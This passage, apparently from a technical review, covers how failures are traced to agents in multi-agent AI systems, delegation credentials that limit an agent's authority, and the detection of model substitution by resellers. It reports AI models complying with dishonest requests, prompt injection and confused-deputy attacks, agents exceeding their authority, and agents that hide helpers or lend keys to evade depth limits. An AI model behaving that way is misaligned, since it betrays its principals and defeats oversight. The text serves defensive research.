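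Errors of meaning can spread further in longer chains of agents. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a measure of this spread rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as pipelines grew from three to seven stages. Faults in tools did not spread, perhaps because a failed tool call is easier to notice than a plausible misunderstanding. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* found that delegating to weaker sub-agents increased errors, but delegating to a sub-agent that was the same strong model as the orchestrator did not.

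### Tracing a failure to an agent

When a chain of agents fails, both people and language models have difficulty identifying which agent went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected records of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, they looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours on this, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial judgments. Language models identified the right agent at best 53.5 percent of the time and the right step at best 14.2 percent of the time.

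Newer methods first map how information moved between steps, then search the map for the error. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model build the map and check it against the original record. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
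|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own collection | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Same collection, automatically designed teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Same collection, one hand-built team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Whole of the same collection | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Failures that researchers caused on purpose | 85.4% | 80.3% |

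An agent can misread a correct result or repeat a wrong one, so knowing where information came from does not settle which agent made the mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether the agent receiving a piece of information introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In one failed run, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Adding these checks to the map improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

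High scores for identifying the step that caused a failure can be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time in their own tests. Most of the failures involved an agent that gave up, and by convention the labels placed the error at the step where it gave up. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and many failures may not have been caused by any single step. Several published methods still clearly beat such simple rules on other tests.

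Even the best-performing method identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of failures across Zhang and colleagues' full collection. That accuracy may be enough for debugging, but it is a poor basis for withholding payment. The earliest decisive error is also narrower than fault. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, it would be the outline with the false citations, and would not include the lawyers' failure to check them. These methods also need a detailed record of the run, which a client may not have if the hired agent belongs to another company.

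### Dishonest requests

The fault can also lie in the request itself. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they made the reports themselves. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75 percent were honest. About half were honest when they trained the machine by choosing example data, and about 15 percent were when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

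Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out what they want. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask AI agents to cheat significantly more than they asked human agents to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted AI agents to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0 percent they wanted human agents to declare.

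Human and AI delegates differed much more. When told to cheat fully, people complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models complied about 95 percent of the time in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than the sentence "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's instructions. A developer would have to write a specific rule like this for every kind of task.

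People may also tolerate dishonesty in the agents they choose. In another experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

### The zone of indifference

The cheating experiments support Tomašev and colleagues' worry about the zone of indifference, that agents in a long chain will each pass on almost any request that breaks no explicit rule. Suppose a dishonest request has to pass through three delegates, who decide independently and pass it on unchanged if they comply. If each person complies 40 percent of the time, the request gets through all three

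0.4³ = 6.4%

of the time. With AI agents that comply 95 percent of the time, it gets through 86 percent of the time. Köbis and colleagues tested only one hop, so this is an illustration and not a measurement. The effect of the explicit ban also fits the argument, because it moved the limit of what the models would do more than a general appeal to ethics did.

The results from teams suggest that the limit also depends on an agent's role. Agents with the same model and safety training were more likely to fix a harmful program when working alone than when responsible for one module. Agents in teams often failed to test the whole program, or saw that something was wrong and left it alone. These failures were, again, a bigger problem than everyone obeying a harmful instruction.

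Liu's chains lost information for another reason. Each agent was told to help the next player, but its note could contain only what it had worked out. Making agents more willing to question instructions would not have recovered rules that no agent in the chain had understood.

Agents sometimes push back, though not always usefully. In *Lost in Delegation*, an orchestrator rejected a sub-agent's correct publication date for a novel because it "remembered" a later one. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about delegates that won't challenge their delegators. They compare this to aviation and medicine, where junior staff may hesitate to question senior colleagues.

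Sun and colleagues tested one way to create the hesitation that Tomašev and colleagues want, by telling agents to check for authorisation before acting. With the same damaged notes, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. But the notes remained damaged, so any later agent that relied on one without checking could still take a forbidden action.

Agents that question everything would be slow. Agents can also cause harm by acting outside their assigned task, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out. A safety lead reduces this risk because only one agent has permission to change other agents' work, and everyone can know which one it is.

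## Credentials that limit what a hired agent may do

An agent can misuse only the access it has, and many agents have more than they need. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9 percent of organisations give AI agents their own identities. The rest run them on shared keys or a person's credentials.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant, an AI agent, to book a trip to Lisbon and lets it log in as her. The assistant can then read her email, use her saved card and open her work files. If it hires a trip-planning agent it found online and passes on her login, the planner can do the same. If the planner then hires a hotel-booking agent and passes on the login again, that agent can too, although Maya has never heard of either.

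A delegation credential is a digital token that shows what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Maya could use one to give the assistant authority for one trip, and each agent could pass on only the part of that authority the next one needs. If she makes her request at 2 p.m., the three hops might look like this.

| Hop | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires | Further hops allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
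| Maya to assistant | Read calendar, search, book flights, book hotels | $1,500 | 2:50 p.m. | 2 |
| Assistant to planner | Search, book flights, book hotels | $1,200 | 2:40 p.m. | 1 |
| Planner to hotel booker | Search, book hotels | $400 | 2:30 p.m. | 0 |

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it rightly holds. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it was allowed to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but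 the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had stolen a password. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not whether the user could.

AI agents have the same weakness because they read text written by strangers. A hotel's web page could contain text that looks like an instruction, and an agent that followed it would be using Maya's authority for somebody else's purposes. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat this as a way around authorisation and not only as a flaw in the model. They argue that a service should check whether the right person authorised this particular action, since an agent with a valid credential can still be acting for the wrong person.

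A narrow credential limits the damage from the trick but doesn't prevent it. A hotel-booking agent with the permissions in the table might book the wrong room, but it couldn't read Maya's email.

### Attenuation as a subset rule

Attenuation is the rule that authority may stay the same or shrink at each hop but never grow. Let *S*ᵢ be the set of actions that the credential permits after hop *i*, *b*ᵢ its spending limit and *t*ᵢ its expiry time. At every hop,

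*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *b*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *t*ᵢ

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Since *S*₃ is contained in *S*₂, and *S*₂ in *S*₁, the hotel booker can't receive a permission that Maya didn't give the assistant. The same is true however long the chain gets.

The rule allows the two sides to be equal, so an assistant that passes on everything it has still obeys it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, deals with this by having software outside the AI model calculate each agent's permissions. The software takes the permissions that the delegator holds and keeps only those that the recipient's role calls for. If the planner's role covers searching, flights, hotels and hire cars, the result is

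{calendar, search, flights, hotels} ∩ {search, flights, hotels, cars} = {search, flights, hotels}

Hire cars are excluded because Maya never allowed them, and the calendar is excluded because the planner's role doesn't need it. But each agent inherits every prohibition that applied to the agents above it, and can't remove any.

The subset rule alone doesn't cap total spending. The planner could give three helpers $1,000 each, and they could spend $3,000 together even though each limit is below the planner's own $1,200. The hotel booker could also use its $400 credential to spend $400 at each of two hotels. Someone therefore has to keep a running total. Muruaga's software updates this total before each action so that two agents can't both spend the last $400.

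### Recording the chain with OAuth

OAuth is the usual way to let one program use another on a person's behalf without sharing the person's password. An authorisation server issues a token that lists what the program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines a standard way to swap one token for another, which agents in a chain can use each time one passes work to the next.

The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it looks as if Maya herself were acting. With delegation, it names both Maya and the agent, which appears in an "act" (actor) claim. Earlier agents can appear in further "act" claims nested inside that one. After three hops, the hotel booker's token might include

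`{"sub": "maya", "act": {"sub": "hotel-booker", "act": {"sub": "planner", "act": {"sub": "assistant"}}}}`

Here "sub" stands for subject. A hotel that receives this token can see that the booker is acting for Maya and that it got the job through the planner and the assistant.

But this record doesn't narrow the agents' authority. The token could name all three agents correctly and still carry the full $1,500 limit and access to Maya's calendar. The server can issue a narrower token on request, and a "may_act" claim can restrict who may act for Maya, but Muruaga points out that the standard doesn't define how authority should shrink with each delegation. The record could help Maya work out afterwards how the hotel booker came to read her calendar, but it wouldn't have stopped the booker from reading it.

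The record of earlier agents is also weak evidence. Under the standard, a service must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step either, so the hotel can't confirm from the nested names alone that the assistant took part.

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to fix this. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to disclose a chain, some of which let the recipient verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for describing actors across several kinds of token. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are working proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the publisher of internet standards, and neither is a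 standard yet.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

An OAuth token can be narrowed only by going back to the server that issued it. Macaroons, which a group of mostly Google researchers introduced in 2014, let whoever holds a token add restrictions to it. They rely on a keyed hash, a calculation *H* that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose Maya's bank issues her a macaroon and keeps a secret key *K*. The signature changes each time someone adds a restriction:

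*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, "Maya's trip")

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "at most $1,200")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "hotels only, at most $400")

The assistant adds the $1,200 limit and gives the planner *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The planner can calculate *s*₂ from *s*₁ and pass it to the hotel booker. It can't calculate *s*₀ from *s*₁, so it can't remove the $1,200 limit. When the hotel booker tries to pay, the bank repeats the calculation from *K* and compares the results.

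But anyone who can check a macaroon this way can also forge one, because both need *K*. That is acceptable when one company issues and checks all the tokens. It works poorly for Maya's trip if an airline, a hotel and a car hire firm all need to check her token, because each could then invent permissions in her name.

Biscuit tokens avoid this problem by using digital signatures, as in-toto does, so a service can check a token without a secret key. A Biscuit is a series of signed blocks. Each block contains the public key for checking the next one, and the holder receives the matching private key, so the holder can add a block but not alter or remove an earlier one. Blocks can contain rules, such as a list of permitted tools or an expiry time, written in a small logic language. The service checks every block and refuses any request that breaks a rule.

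Neither type of token forces an agent to add a restriction, so a careless assistant can still pass on exactly what it received.

### Limits on further hiring

Maya may also want to limit how long the chain can grow. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe a depth limit *K*, which is unrelated to the secret key above. If *K* is 0, the agent can't delegate, and if *K* is 1, it can delegate one more level down. Maya gives the assistant a limit of 2, which leaves the planner with 1 and the hotel booker with 0.

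Limiting further delegation is a much older idea than AI agents. IETF's *SPKI Certificate Theory*, published in 1999, compared three options, which were no control over further delegation, a yes-or-no setting, and a numeric limit, and adopted the yes-or-no setting. A numeric limit gives Maya more precise control, but she has to guess how many hops the job needs. If she sets the limit at 2 and the planner has to go through a wholesaler to reach the hotel booker, the booking will fail.

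A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many others each agent hires. With *K* at 1, the planner could hire a hundred hotel bookers at the same level.

### Four designs from 2026

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) builds the Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit tokens. In Maya's case, the token's first block would contain her permissions, spending limit, depth limit and expiry time. The assistant and the planner would each add a block that names the next agent, narrows its permissions and gives a reason for the handover. After the booking, the hotel booker could add a block reporting what it did and the cost, though by default nobody else confirms that report.

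Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, so Maya's three-hop token would be roughly 1,200 to 1,300 bytes. Checking it would take 0.25 milliseconds with Prakash's Python software and 0.40 with the Rust version. In a trial with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds, so the delay is not a good reason to leave out the check.

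Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, such as forged and expired tokens, but didn't stop agents from delegating beyond the depth limit or leaving the reason for a handover blank. The check for a blank reason is easy to pass, since any text will do. Repeating an attack 100 times mostly shows that the software behaves consistently, and provides little evidence of how it would handle attacks that Prakash didn't try.

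Spending limits in this protocol apply to each token separately, and Prakash leaves it to the software that runs the agents to keep a running total. The protocol also has no way to cancel tokens and relies on them expiring within an hour. If Maya changed her mind at 2:10, the hotel booker could still book a room until its token expired at 2:30.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, instead use a central record of who has delegated to whom. When an agent asks to open a file, the system looks for an unbroken chain of delegation back to a person who may open it, and checks that the agent is working in the right context. If Maya cancels the assistant's authority at 2:10, the planner and the hotel booker fail their next check too. In tests with up to 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, though some were much slower. But every agent has to use the same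 trusted system, which is reasonable inside one company but much harder to arrange when the planner and the hotel booker belong to firms that Maya's company has never dealt with.

Muruaga's Bounded Agents sends every action through a gateway outside the model. The gateway narrows permissions and can also block combinations of actions that are harmless separately. For example, an agent may need to read Maya's passport details and email hotels, but she might not want it to do both in one session. In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, the gateway allowed the 23 requests it should have allowed and refused the other 76.

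Muruaga tested the gateway by inserting an attacker's chosen action into the agent's work, so that the test did not rely on a model to resist manipulation. Across four kinds of task, 75 to 100 percent of attempts to send data to an outsider succeeded without the gateway, and none succeeded with it. This result depends on someone writing a complete list of forbidden combinations. In another test, removing a single pair from the list let 39.9 percent of data-stealing attacks through. The gateway also did little to stop attacks that needed only one permitted action, and 60.4 percent of them still succeeded.

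The gateway sometimes blocks legitimate work as well. The task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower with it, or 8.6 points lower if a person could approve certain blocked actions. The drop was smallest for travel tasks, at 4 points without human approval and almost nothing with it. Completion of banking tasks fell by 18.8 points without approval and 10 points with it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegation capability tokens, which would add restrictions to an existing credential, as macaroons and Biscuit do. Their example is a Google Drive token that only allows reading a single project folder. They also suggest controlling which permissions an agent may grant to others. An assistant might be able to book a hotel but not to judge whether an unfamiliar planner is trustworthy. In that case, an outside checker could approve the handover. Tomašev and colleagues have not published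 an implementation, so there are no measurements to compare.

| Design | Where the limits are kept | Time for a check | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash | In a token that travels with the task | 0.25 to 0.40 ms for three hops | No running total of spending | Internet-Draft with working code |
| Ibrahim and Li | In a central record | Median under 7 ms | Needs one system that everyone trusts | Research code |
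| Muruaga | At a gateway that checks every action | 0.24 ms or less for 99% of checks | Harm from a single permitted action | Research code |
| Tomašev and colleagues | In a token | Not measured | Untested | Proposal |

The times come from different computers and cover different work, so they don't show which design is fastest. But they suggest that all three working systems are quick compared with an AI model, which often takes seconds to respond.

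### Testing a chain of Agent2Agent messages

Agent2Agent, a protocol for handing tasks between agents, leaves most decisions about authority to other systems. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested how much protection developers could add without changing the protocol. They simulated a medical claim passing from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and finally to an insurer's. They added one layer of checks at a time and tried 15 attacks.

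| Configuration | What it added | Attacks stopped by the new layer | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing | None | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement about the agent making the request | None in these tests | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | A protected record of the original authority and the chain | Nine, including a changed amount or beneficiary, an unauthorised agent in the chain, and reused or expired authority | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
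| C3 | A signature on every request | Five, including impersonation, altered text and a repeated request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The only attack on C1's signed statement took place with C3 switched on, and C3 detected the change first, so C1 may look useless here. The processing times exclude network delays, so a real exchange would take longer.

Together the layers stopped 14 of the 15 attacks. In the remaining attack, the researchers expanded the authority that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent to include approving reimbursements. C2 accepted the change because it checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but never compared their permissions. The result shows in practice how a system can record a chain correctly and still let authority grow. It doesn't mean that an outsider could have got a false claim through the whole system, because the researchers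 tested this check on its own.

In a separate experiment, all the agents that created or checked the authority record shared one secret key. The hospital's agent used the key to produce a valid new record that raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted it. A macaroon that many companies can check creates the same problem.

These gaps need separate fixes. If the insurer's agent had compared permissions, it would have caught the added permission but not the forged €9,000 limit, which matched the claim. If the patient's agent had signed the original limit with its own private key, the hospital's agent couldn't have changed it, but the insurer's agent would still have needed to compare permissions at each hop. Donno and colleagues recommend both measures.

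### Standards, drafts and systems in use

OAuth is widely used, including in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Token exchange has been a published IETF specification since 2020. But Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth works well for one hop but poorly for longer chains, and that no production-ready standard traced authority through several agents back to a person. Biscuit has a published specification and well-tested software, but it is only a token format, so two companies that use it still have to agree on how to identify agents and name permissions.

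The parts of agent credential systems in commercial use mostly establish which program is making a request. The payments company Block, for example, runs a system that combines OAuth with short-lived certificates for individual programs. A hotel could use such a certificate to confirm that a request came from a particular company's booking agent, but not to find out what the customer had authorised the agent to do.

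Some of the drafts are at a very early stage. One of the more ambitious IETF proposals for agent identity still had "TODO Security" in place of its security section when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it. The working systems are largely untested outside research. Prakash ran the Agent Identity Protocol on a single computer, and Muruaga has no results from real companies. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources up to mid-2026 and found few documented deployments that reliably traced an agent's actions to a person, kept those actions within what the person had delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

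### Turning a request into permissions

Even with a perfect credential, someone has to decide what it should permit. Suppose Maya forwards a long email thread about a conference and tells her assistant to "summarise this". The assistant needs to read the thread, and it may also need the attachments, the programme on the conference website and an earlier email that someone mentions. If its permissions cover only the thread, the summary may leave out the venue. If they cover her whole inbox, a malicious email could trick the assistant into using access that the summary did not require.

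Ibrahim and Li argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions in advance, so it is more practical to limit which files and accounts it can reach. These limits help when the boundary is clear, such as a single folder, but they don't control what happens to information after the agent reads it. For example, an assistant with permission to read a message thread could include someone's passport number in a summary and send it to a planner.

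Everyone in the chain must also interpret permissions the same way. If Maya's company allows "travel purchases" and the hotel booker asks for "lodging reservations", a computer can't apply the subset rule until someone has specified that lodging is a kind of travel. Otsuka and colleagues found no shared vocabulary for such comparisons across services. A company can write its own, but the other companies in Maya's chain would have to use it too.

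Broad categories make the job easier but let more attacks through. In the tests with inserted actions, 18 attacks got past Muruaga's gateway, and 12 of them created a calendar event. The legitimate task also involved an action of that type, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the two.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest granting sensitive permissions only when the agent needs them, with a person's approval where appropriate. The assistant could start with access to the thread and ask Maya before opening anything else. This works if it asks rarely, but if it asks twenty times a day, she will probably start approving requests without reading them.

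### Poor work and undisclosed helpers

A valid credential is no evidence that an agent will do the job well. The hotel booker could book the wrong nights, or a room an hour from the conference, while staying within its $400 limit and its list of permitted actions. It might also book well once and badly the next time, because the same model can respond differently to the same request.

A credential also doesn't show who helped the agent. The hotel booker has a depth limit of 0, so it can't pass its authority to another agent. But it can send Maya's requirements to a different company's AI model, ask which hotel to choose and then make the booking itself. The helper doesn't need a credential, so it doesn't appear in the chain. Every signature is valid, and every check in the four designs could pass.

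The hotel booker could also lend the helper its private key. This would break the depth limit, but the hotel would see only a valid signature from the booker. The plan for a consultant's report has the same problem, since Ben could sign a draft that a freelancer had written. A depth limit controls who can use Maya's authority directly, not who does the work, so finding out which agent or model produced a result takes other evidence.

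Maya can at least limit what an undisclosed helper learns. If the planner gives the hotel booker only the city, dates and budget, the booker can't pass on her passport number or the rest of her email.

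## Evidence of which agent or model did the work

An undisclosed helper can also be the AI model that an agent runs on. In model substitution, a provider charges for one model but supplies answers from another, usually a cheaper one, without telling the client. This is the closest machine counterpart of a contractor who secretly passes the work on to someone else.

A provider can save money by replacing the promised model with a smaller one or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. It may also redirect requests to another model when the promised one is overloaded. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect substitution and found that quantised copies were especially hard to spot. Software trained to distinguish the copies' text from the original model's did no better than guessing,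 although earlier researchers had told unrelated models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, because the answer usually gives only the model's family and the provider can instruct it to give a different name.

### Audits of resold models

Most audits have looked at resellers, which offer many developers' models through one account, often more cheaply or in countries the developers don't serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and audited three of them. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten resellers, and *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20.

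| Audit | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Matching answers to a library of known models | 11 of 24 offerings (eight models at each of three resellers) matched a different model |
| Lin and colleagues | Software trained to recognise each model's answers | At three of the nine resellers offering GPT-5, it recognised fewer than half the answers as GPT-5's, compared with 97% for the official service |
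| Wu and colleagues | Comparing accuracy with the official service | Nine of 20 resellers were less accurate on at least one model |

None of the auditors could see which model had run, but the evidence that something differed is fairly strong. When Zhang and colleagues tested their matching method on models whose identity they knew, it missed 5 percent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases, so false alarms would explain at most about one of the 11 mismatches.

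The evidence about what the resellers supplied instead is weaker. At two of them, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly do so well, so the method may have detected a real difference but misidentified the substitute. In four of the other mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same developer, which isn't obviously worse for the client.

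A client can also get the right model but worse service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the matching test at all three resellers, but through them it answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent through Google directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Wu and colleagues ran the most recent audit, on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. One reseller's Opus answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 percent for the official service, while another reseller was flagged for a gap of less than 6 points. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six resellers were flagged both times, but seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. A client who tests a reseller once therefore learns little about how it will behave next month.

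Paying more does not reliably protect buyers. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten cheaper resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy. Neither group chose its resellers at random. The results also don't show how often the developers themselves substitute models.

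The bill can be wrong too. Five of the resellers in the November audit reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens.

### Comparing answers

The cheapest test asks a model to pick a number or a colour at random. Language models favour some options over others, and their preferences differ between models, so the answers can serve as a fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five such questions. It puts each one to the official model 1,000 times and to the reseller 50 times, then compares the two sets of answers.

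Suppose one question asks for a colour.

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official model, 1,000 answers | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Reseller, 50 answers | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Expected from the reseller if both use the same model | 29.3 | 15.5 | 5.2 |

The expected numbers come from pooling all 1,050 answers. A chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, for both rows of answers. Here the total is 18.0, and two identical models would produce a gap that large only about once in 8,000 tries. The auditor then combines the results from the five questions as

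*T* = average of tan(π(½ − *p*))

where *p* is the probability for each question. A very small *p* gives a huge value, so one revealing question can outweigh four useless ones. If *p* is 0.5 for the other four colour or number questions, the combined probability is still only about 0.0006.

With 250 requests, Miao and colleagues made the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of the four models whose costs they analysed. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to build a reusable reference set. They ran these tests on models they chose themselves, not on live resellers.

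The method assumes that both services use the same settings, since a changed setting can make it flag the right model. It also assumes that the reseller doesn't recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

A provider can also escape detection by mixing models. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family. Their accuracy test caught every case of complete replacement, but only 4 percent of cases in which Luna supplied a quarter of the answers. Cai and colleagues found a similar weakness in another statistical test. When a provider used a quantised copy for a fifth of the requests, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

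### Checking token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. Some providers report these probabilities. An auditor with a copy of the promised model can run the same text through it and check whether the probabilities match.

Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only test, but the same model produces slightly different probabilities on different hardware. Providers can also withhold the probabilities, as did four of the 11 that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025.

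*DiFR* (2025) adds the random seed, the starting value that determines all the random numbers. With the seed and the probabilities, an auditor can work out each token the promised model should have chosen. This takes one pass over the finished text, which is much faster than generating it again. But the provider has to record how it chose each token, and the auditor needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An ordinary client can therefore use this method on open models, but only the developer could use it on a closed one.

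### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. It can provide evidence about a model in four steps.

1. The provider loads the model and the program that runs it into the isolated area.
2. The chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
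3. The client compares the hash with the one she expects for the promised model.
4. She sends her request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area, so the provider can't divert it to another machine.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2025 with a small model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, speed fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3 percent. With a single request, it fell by 15 percent. A busy provider could easily accept a 3 percent slowdown, but it has to choose to offer the service.

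The client must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection. She also needs to know the correct hash. She can calculate it herself for an open model, but for a closed one she depends on the developer to publish it.

Wu and colleagues mention a simpler remedy for resold access. The developer could sign each response along with details such as the model's name, so that the reseller could not alter either without invalidating the signature. The client would still have to trust the developer's claim about which model it ran.

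### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. The provider then expresses the model's calculation as a long list of equations and proves that they all hold for those weights.

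The client's computer sends random challenges that a provider with a false result would almost certainly fail. Checking the equations one by one could take longer than running the model. One common technique, sumcheck, reduces a claim about a sum of 2*ⁿ* terms to *n* rounds of challenges, so a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia and colleagues list an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 92.5 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, using one graphics chip. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof costs about 6.4 cents, takes up 135 megabytes and can be checked in 19 seconds on one processor core.

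Sable proves that particular weights produced a given text from a given prompt, including any random choices made along the way. This required Solberg to replace the model's usual arithmetic, whose rounding varies between machines, with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. On one test, the converted model's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time, though two other models converted this way stayed within 1.7 points of their originals on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks.

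Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that keeps the weights hidden. It handles about 111 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model, but by default each proof checks only one newly written token.

| Evidence | What the client or auditor needs | Cost | Main assumption |
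|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Access to the official model | Up to 5 cents for 250 requests | The provider doesn't recognise the test |
| Token probabilities | The weights and the provider's records | One pass of the model over the text | The provider keeps and shares accurate records |
| Trusted hardware | The correct hash | 3% to 15% less speed | The chip and its manufacturer are trustworthy |
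| Proof | A commitment to the right weights | 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | The cryptography is sound |

At Solberg's prices, a proof costs about $16 per million tokens. Miao and colleagues list a price of $0.15 per million tokens for text from gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Proving everything such a model writes could therefore raise the total cost about a hundredfold.

A client could instead demand proofs for a few answers that she picks at random after delivery. If a provider substituted a cheaper model for one answer in five, 20 proofs would have a 98.8 percent chance of exposing it and would cost about $1.28. Substitution at this rate is hard to detect with statistical tests. But the provider would have to agree in advance to run the provable version of the model and keep what it needs to produce the proofs later.

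Neither trusted hardware nor a proof rules out undisclosed help from another model. The promised model's input can include web pages, files and the results of other programs, and one of those programs could be another company's model. The proof that the promised model wrote the final text would still be valid, so the client would need to inspect the input as well as the answer to notice the help.

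### Signed records of outputs and handovers

Evidence can also show which company released a piece of work and who hired that company. Suppose Maya receives a confirmation for a hotel room that doesn't exist. The hotel booker's company denies sending it, and the planner's company denies hiring the hotel booker. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a proposal by Liu and Yu (August 2026), addresses two gaps in the evidence that could settle the dispute.

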